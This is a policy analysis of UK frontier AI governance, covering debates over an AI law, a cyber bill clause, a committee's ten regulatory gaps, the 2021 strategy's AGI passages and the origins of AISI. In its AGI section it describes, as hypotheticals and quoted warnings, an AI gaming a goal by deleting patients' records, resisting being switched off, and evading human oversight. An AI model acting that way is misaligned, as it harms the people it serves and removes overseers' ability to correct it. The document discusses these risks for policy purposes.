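The Burnham government has not ruled out a law. As AI minister, Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was less open to one at the Labour conference soon afterwards. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that would surpass human abilities. He argued that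 Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model.

Lawyers disputed the legal half of this argument. John Buyers of the firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position, because a developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Copyright law is also a poor tool for controlling models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Even if Narayan were right about British developers, his argument would hardly apply to the American and Chinese models that people in Britain use.

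Ministers have meanwhile put more effort into loosening rules. A government witness said in evidence published by the UK Parliament that "static forms of regulation" may not suit AI, and pointed to the AI Growth Lab, a scheme for testing products under temporarily relaxed rules. The scheme is close to one of the options officials listed in 2021, which was to remove regulatory burdens.

### The October clause

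On 19 October 2026 the government put forward its first proposal for legal powers over AI developers, as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which otherwise updates the security duties of organisations such as data centre operators and digital service providers. The amendment's official purpose, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is to help the government understand how security incidents involving AI occur and stop them from happening again. Detailed rules would follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry.

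Critics thought the powers were much broader. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill. In the example of the bank and the hospital, the sector regulators cannot regulate the developer directly. A power like this would apply to the developer, but only for cyber security, so it would probably still not cover a model that misjudged loan applicants.

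Smith also objects to the procedure, because ministers introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left Parliament perhaps a single day to examine it. The complaint is fair, since the power's practical effect depends on rules that nobody has written yet.

The bill was not yet law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). That article is about incident reporting and does not mention AI developers, so it does not show whether the clause has survived in its original form.

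### Ten gaps

Five days before the government tabled the clause, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced a long-term inquiry into AI. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond.

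The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The committee concluded that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It praised AISI's research but noted that AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. That cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

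The committee identified ten gaps, which cover most of a model's life.

| Stage | What the committee found missing or too weak |
|---|---|
| Before release | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk; legal powers to get access to models; independent checks on companies' safety claims; controls on training, containment and use inside the company; evidence of safety |
| During and after release | Mandatory incident reports; powers to restrict or halt deployment; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
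| When something goes wrong | Liability and redress; protection for whistleblowers |

Defining acceptable harm may be the hardest of these to put right, and several of the others depend on it. An official cannot sensibly halt a model for being too dangerous until somebody has decided how much danger is acceptable. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, records continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection need much less agreement, so Parliament could act on them sooner.

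The committee suggested that Britain may need a combination of five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It did not propose replacing sector regulators with a single AI law. The duty to prevent harm is the largest departure from the 2021 policy, because it would apply to the company that builds a model, whatever sector its customers work in.

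Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party. On 30 November Byrne asked the prime minister about the dangers of companies using AI to improve AI. According to Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham replied by reading from a letter AISI had just sent him, which warned that this practice was already speeding up development. He wanted the day to mark "the start of a new conversation about AI".

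### Whether a British law would work

Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law. He told the BBC that taking a legal step risked losing access to frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also defended the existing sector-based oversight (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*), which is much the same approach that ministers chose in 2018 and kept in 2021.

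He noted that companies in the United States and China develop most frontier AI, which limits what a British law could do (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)). The committee agrees about where the developers are, but in Constantin's account Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. In the same way, Britain already requires imported cars and medicines to meet British rules before they can be sold, wherever they are made.

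Byrne's answer works for only some of the ten gaps. Britain could require safety evidence, incident reports and access for testers as conditions of sale. It would have much less influence over how an American company trains a model or uses it internally before offering it to anyone. Conditions of sale also work poorly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because there may be no seller to hold responsible and no way to recall the copies. The committee worries about these models, many of which are Chinese.

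Reynolds has a real concern about access to AI models but little evidence of how large the problem is. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU has an AI law as well as other strict digital rules. If regulation explained the whole difference between the UK and the EU, it would account for four releases in every 100, some of which were delayed rather than withheld.

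However, the comparison may make the case for a law look stronger than it is. The EU is a much larger market, so companies have more reason to accept its rules than Britain's. Missing a few releases could also matter a great deal if they included the strongest tools for finding security flaws, since attackers elsewhere might have them first. Britain's 7% arose without any frontier AI law, so existing rules or commercial choices must already cause some delay.

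Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Companies share unreleased models with AISI voluntarily, and might share less with a body that could use the results against them. But as the committee complains, an arrangement that lasts only while the government asks for nothing binding is a weak foundation for public safety. Having AISI do research while another body enforces the law might reduce the problem, though companies would still wonder what the researchers passed on to the regulator.

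A narrow British law might also add less burden than Reynolds suggests. In the June debate, Alexander said the Trump administration had just issued an executive order compelling developers to submit new frontier models for review. If American companies must prepare for that review anyway, Britain could accept much of the same evidence. Within Reynolds's own government, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called that week for testing before release to become the norm, although that would not necessarily require a law. If Smith reads the October clause correctly, it already carries some of the risk to access that Reynolds gave as his reason for not legislating.

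Reynolds and Byrne are closer on international rules. Burnham has said he will use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to develop a global code on AI, and the committee is gathering evidence on a convention for the same year. Shared rules would give companies less reason to avoid Britain, since they would face similar duties elsewhere. But the rules would need the support of the United States and China, and Reynolds himself described much of the race as a contest between the two.

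## AGI risk: what the strategy said and how the Taskforce and AISI came about

The 2021 strategy has two short passages on artificial general intelligence (AGI), published five years before Liam Byrne asked Burnham about the related danger of AI that improves AI. The government was worried about "non-aligned" AGI, its word for AI whose behaviour does not follow human aims and values. Suppose a hospital asks a system to shorten its waiting list, and the system works out that deleting patients' names is quicker than treating them. If the system is an ordinary program, somebody notices and switches it off. The fear is that an AGI would foresee this, try to prevent it, and be capable enough to succeed.

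### What ministers wrote

The UK government began the first passage, "The longer term", sceptically, noting that researchers had made promises about AI since the 1950s and that the results had always stayed "about 20 years away". It conceded that AGI might seem like science fiction and put the effects of existing systems first. It then took "the firm stance" that it was critical to watch how the technology developed, take the possibility of AGI seriously, and steer AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction".

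Three footnotes support this. In the web version, they cite a 2016 article in *Technology Review*, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", the 2019 book *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a 2021 paper on the ethics of AI by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Officials used the article and the book to show that concern about non-aligned systems was not confined to the fringes of the field. Russell also co-wrote the article. He is not a fringe figure, having co-written a standard AI textbook, but one professor's views are weak evidence about a whole discipline, and a survey of researchers would have been better.

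Ministers added that AI could change the world long before any system "wakes up". The phrase confuses awareness with the ability to do harm. A hospital's AI system could do harm without being aware if it had a badly specified goal and the ability to pursue it.

The second passage closes the pillar on governance. In its opening sentence, the one usually quoted, the government states that it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which it expected to change Britain and other countries in ways nobody could predict. Here ministers accepted that AGI could be dangerous, which goes further than taking its possibility seriously, as they did in the first passage. They then turned immediately to deepfakes, disinformation and attacks on infrastructure. Neither passage defines AGI, so readers could not tell from the strategy what event would show that the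 risk had come closer.

### Four commitments without a budget

Saying that it took the risk seriously did not commit the government to any action. The commitments that followed were more concrete, but ministers set no budget or measure of success for them.

| Commitment | Deadline | What ministers had reported by July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning (looking for early signs of change) for AI safety | 6 months | Nothing |
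| Coordinate a cross-government assessment of long-term AI safety and risks, including technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure | None | A review of computing needs, but for AI and research in general |
| Monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly | None | Nothing |
| Work with national security bodies, defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risks | 12 months and beyond | Nothing |

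The first two may be the same piece of work, because horizon scanning appears in the strategy's summary of actions but not in the detailed list for the governance pillar, while the cross-government assessment appears in the detailed list but not in the summary. If they are the same, the assessment was also due by March 2022.

The UK government reported the results in its Action Plan, which did not mention AGI. The plan did report that the Ministry of Defence had published a policy on the safe and responsible use of AI and that the National Security and Investment Act had come into operation. These two supporting measures deal with the armed forces' own systems and with foreign takeovers, so they would do little about a non-aligned AGI that an American company built in America.

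Officials may have done more than they published, particularly on catastrophic risks, where the intelligence agencies rarely describe their work. The later record makes this less likely. In March 2023, a year after the deadline for horizon scanning, ministers were still proposing a central function to do it. That August, the research centres CETaS and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for policymakers. It found the UK inadequately resilient to AI risks, according to CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023).

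### Where the language came from

Supporters of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that works on extreme risks, credit it with getting AGI into the strategy. Their evidence is *Future Proof*, a report published sixteen weeks before the strategy. In it, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) set out what the government should do about engineered pandemics, AI and other threats. They warned that human-level AI "not aligned with the objectives and values of humans" would pose an extreme risk, and explicitly asked ministers to include such risks in the forthcoming AI strategy.

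Several of their proposals resemble what ministers later promised.

| Proposal in *Future Proof* | Cost per year | Nearest commitment in the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Better foresight and tracking of progress in AI | £600,000 | Horizon scanning and closer monitoring |
| A scheme to bring technical AI experts into government | £1.5 million | Evaluate the government's technical expertise |
| Free computing power for AI safety and other socially useful research | £35 million | Assess the value of research infrastructure |
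| Stress-testing of AI systems throughout their working lives | £200,000 | None in the passages on AGI |
| Keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons | Not costed | None in the passages on AGI |

In the first three rows of the table, the think tank wanted the government to build or buy something, while ministers promised to study or monitor the issue. If officials did borrow from the report, they left out the expensive proposals. The costed proposals in the table total £37.3 million a year, nearly all of it for computing.

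The resemblance suggests borrowing but does not prove it. The British government routinely does horizon scanning, and Ord and colleagues praised it for doing so. None of the strategy's 54 footnotes cites *Future Proof*. When ministers thanked the AI Council for gathering evidence, they did not mention the think tank.

The researchers also had personal connections to government. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had advised the prime minister's office, and Sophie Dannreuther had worked as a consultant in the Cabinet Office. Jess Whittlestone, who contributed to the chapter on AI, had advised the Office for AI, which wrote the strategy. This last connection would matter most, but the claim comes from the think tank's own staff announcement, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, and the announcement does not date the advice or describe its subject. These researchers probably influenced the text, if only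 because few other people in Britain were making such specific proposals on AGI to ministers in 2021, but the extent of their influence is unknown.

### The reception

Ord welcomed the strategy in a joint statement with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. They said the government was "taking a leadership position" by accepting a duty to anticipate the risks of AI, and they asked for money in that autumn's Spending Review. They were not neutral, since ministers had adopted ideas close to Ord's own. They also overstated one commitment, listing "boosting compute capacity for academics" when ministers had promised only to review how much computing power the country needed. By February 2022 they had made the case again in *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, 2022), a paper that covered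 AI and biosecurity.

A common objection is that speculation about AGI distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. This objection is weak against the strategy, which has only a few paragraphs on AGI and puts present systems first in them. It became much stronger in 2023, when money and ministers' time began to go to long-term risk. Wendy Hall made a version of it when she complained that skills and adoption had slipped while the government prepared its safety summit.

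### AGI in the white paper

The UK Government was more specific about the danger in its white paper of March 2023. It gave "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", alongside biosecurity, as an example of risks with high impact but low probability. In 2021 it had offered no view of the probability. In the white paper it also proposed a central risk function, a team of officials and outside experts who would identify and rank risks that no single regulator covered. If a serious risk fell outside every regulator's remit, the team would suggest a remedy, such as changing a regulator's remit.

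They also said that supporting innovation meant tolerating some risk, and that the team should learn from industries that record their failures and near misses. This works well for harms that are frequent and limited. For example, a hospital can learn from one bad diagnosis how to prevent others. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it, so learning would depend on near misses and on having people who can recognise them.

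The white paper also suggested monitoring the computing power that developers use to train large models, possibly with a legal duty to report models above a certain size. Computing power is easier to measure than data or talent. Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the monitoring proposal and the risk function in comments published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But almost a year later the House of Lords was still looking for the risk function, among other central functions, and the reporting duty never became law.

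### From the Taskforce to AISI

The government moved much faster outside the regulatory framework. In March 2023 it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The government wrote in the white paper that the Taskforce would build British capability and help the country benefit from these models, so it did not begin as a safety body.

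Ministers gave the Taskforce £100 million in April 2023 and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair in June. Hogarth had warned in the *Financial Times* that spring about a race towards "God-like AI". By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and worked mainly on safety, and the leading companies had agreed to let it test their models.

The fullest account of what followed is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, said that the £100 million covered two financial years and that the government would continue funding at that level until the end of the decade. That is about £50 million a year, more than the total for all the costed AI proposals in *Future Proof*. Mian said officials had worried that specialists might not join, but people from universities and the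 companies had wanted to. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the head of GCHQ sat on the advisory board. Jade Leung, another contributor to *Future Proof*, later became chief technology officer of the institute that grew out of the Taskforce.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Matt Clifford, one of his two representatives for the summit, explained the timing to MPs. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, its best model, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million. Clifford expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models of 2024, and nobody could say in advance what those models could do.

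The 28 countries at the summit, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of frontier AI that created no legal duties. They also asked Bengio to chair a scientific report on these risks, loosely modelled on the reports of the UN's climate panel. In a separate session without China, nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release.

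At the end of the summit, Sunak turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Mian and Clifford gave the committee several reasons why companies' own testing was not enough:

- Companies do not know enough about the most serious cyber and biological threats, because much of that knowledge is secret.
- OpenAI could spend six months testing GPT-4 because it had no close competitor. With rivals, every month of testing would cost a company customers.
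- A company that tests its own model is, in Sunak's phrase, marking its own homework.
- The science of testing was so new that it needed public money.

What a tester can learn depends on the kind of access it has. Clifford's principle was that AISI should get a model in the same form as the public would. If a company offers only a chatbot, AISI can test the chatbot. If customers can retrain the model on their own data, AISI has to test retraining too, because a hostile customer could retrain it on dangerous biology. If the company will publish the whole model, AISI needs the whole model. The principle's weakness is that thieves or the company's own staff may have fuller access than the public. AISI also arranged for the companies not to train on its questions, so that the tests would not teach later models anything harmful.

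In an early test, AISI's researchers varied the hints about social class in their prompts to a model, and found that it gave less ambitious advice when the hints suggested a working-class user. They presented this finding at the summit, where bias was on the agenda as a safety issue. Mian said that the press had "massively oversold" the split between people who cared about present harms and those who cared about existential risk.

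That position changed in February 2025, when Labour ministers renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan described its subject as risks "with serious security implications", including chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous systems. In the same answer, which Parallel Parliament records, he said the possibility of AGI "must be taken seriously", almost exactly what ministers had written in 2021. In November 2026 Burnham read MPs a warning from AISI that also concerned control, saying that AI was speeding up its own development.

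AISI, now in the Cabinet Office, still cannot compel companies to act. In 2023 Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". After the King's Speech of July 2024, a minister said in a written parliamentary answer that a new law would put the institute on a statutory footing, with a permanent remit, but that law never came. Ministers have since described a more modest role for AISI. In a Lords debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a minister said that its findings would inform the existing regulators. A peer replied that superintelligent AI still presented risks, and quoted the head of MI5 on AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control".

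### Whether the strategy led to AISI

The case for a causal link is that ministers in 2021 listed much of what AISI now does. They wanted technical expertise, closer monitoring of progress, and joint work on catastrophic risks between researchers and the security services. AISI's staff test new models for dangerous abilities, and its first advisory board included both Bengio and the head of GCHQ. The published commitments may also have helped sympathetic officials argue in 2023 that safety work was already government policy.

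For eighteen months ministers reported almost nothing on the strategy's commitments on AGI risk, and then they built the AI Safety Institute in about eight months. The strategy had not changed, so something other than the strategy must explain the sudden speed.

Several things may have led the government to create the Taskforce and AISI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the UK Government's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) credits that year's new models with greatly increasing the attention paid to AI. In March 2023 prominent researchers called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank with most reason to claim credit for what the strategy said in 2021, also pointed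 to the heightened concern since March in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*. Sunak took a personal interest and, according to Mian, gave the summit a "massive amount of time". In June, Tony Blair and William Hague used the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* to call for a national laboratory that would work with companies and other countries on safe AI, which is closer to AISI than anything the strategy described.

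The Taskforce's original purpose is further evidence against the link. If ministers had been carrying out their 2021 commitments, they would presumably have given the Taskforce a safety role from the start. The United States also announced an AI safety institute in the week of the Bletchley summit, so the events of 2023 could lead to such a body in a country without the 2021 strategy, although British diplomacy may have encouraged the Americans.

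By then the government's view of the danger had changed too. In a paper with five scenarios for 2030, it argued that a model's risks come from what the model can do and how people use it, and that a frontier model could be dangerous without being AGI. Officials could not rule out an existential threat, though they noted that many experts thought one highly unlikely. AISI can test whether a model helps with biological weapons even if no one calls it AGI, so its task is much more practical than the one ministers described in 2021.

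The strategy and AISI could also be similar because both drew on a small group of researchers in Oxford, Cambridge and London who had been making the same proposals for years. Some of them probably influenced the 2021 text, and at least one helped to run the institute. If so, AISI would look much the same even if officials had cut both passages from the strategy, as long as the same people were available when Sunak became interested. This seems the most likely explanation, with the strategy helping a little.

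Government files could settle the question, especially the business case for the £100 million and the advice officials gave Sunak between March and June 2023. If those papers cite the 2021 commitments, or if staff already working on long-term risk at the Office for AI moved to the Taskforce, the strategy deserves more credit. Early drafts of the strategy, and the Office for AI's correspondence with the think tank, would show who wrote the sentence about non-aligned AGI.
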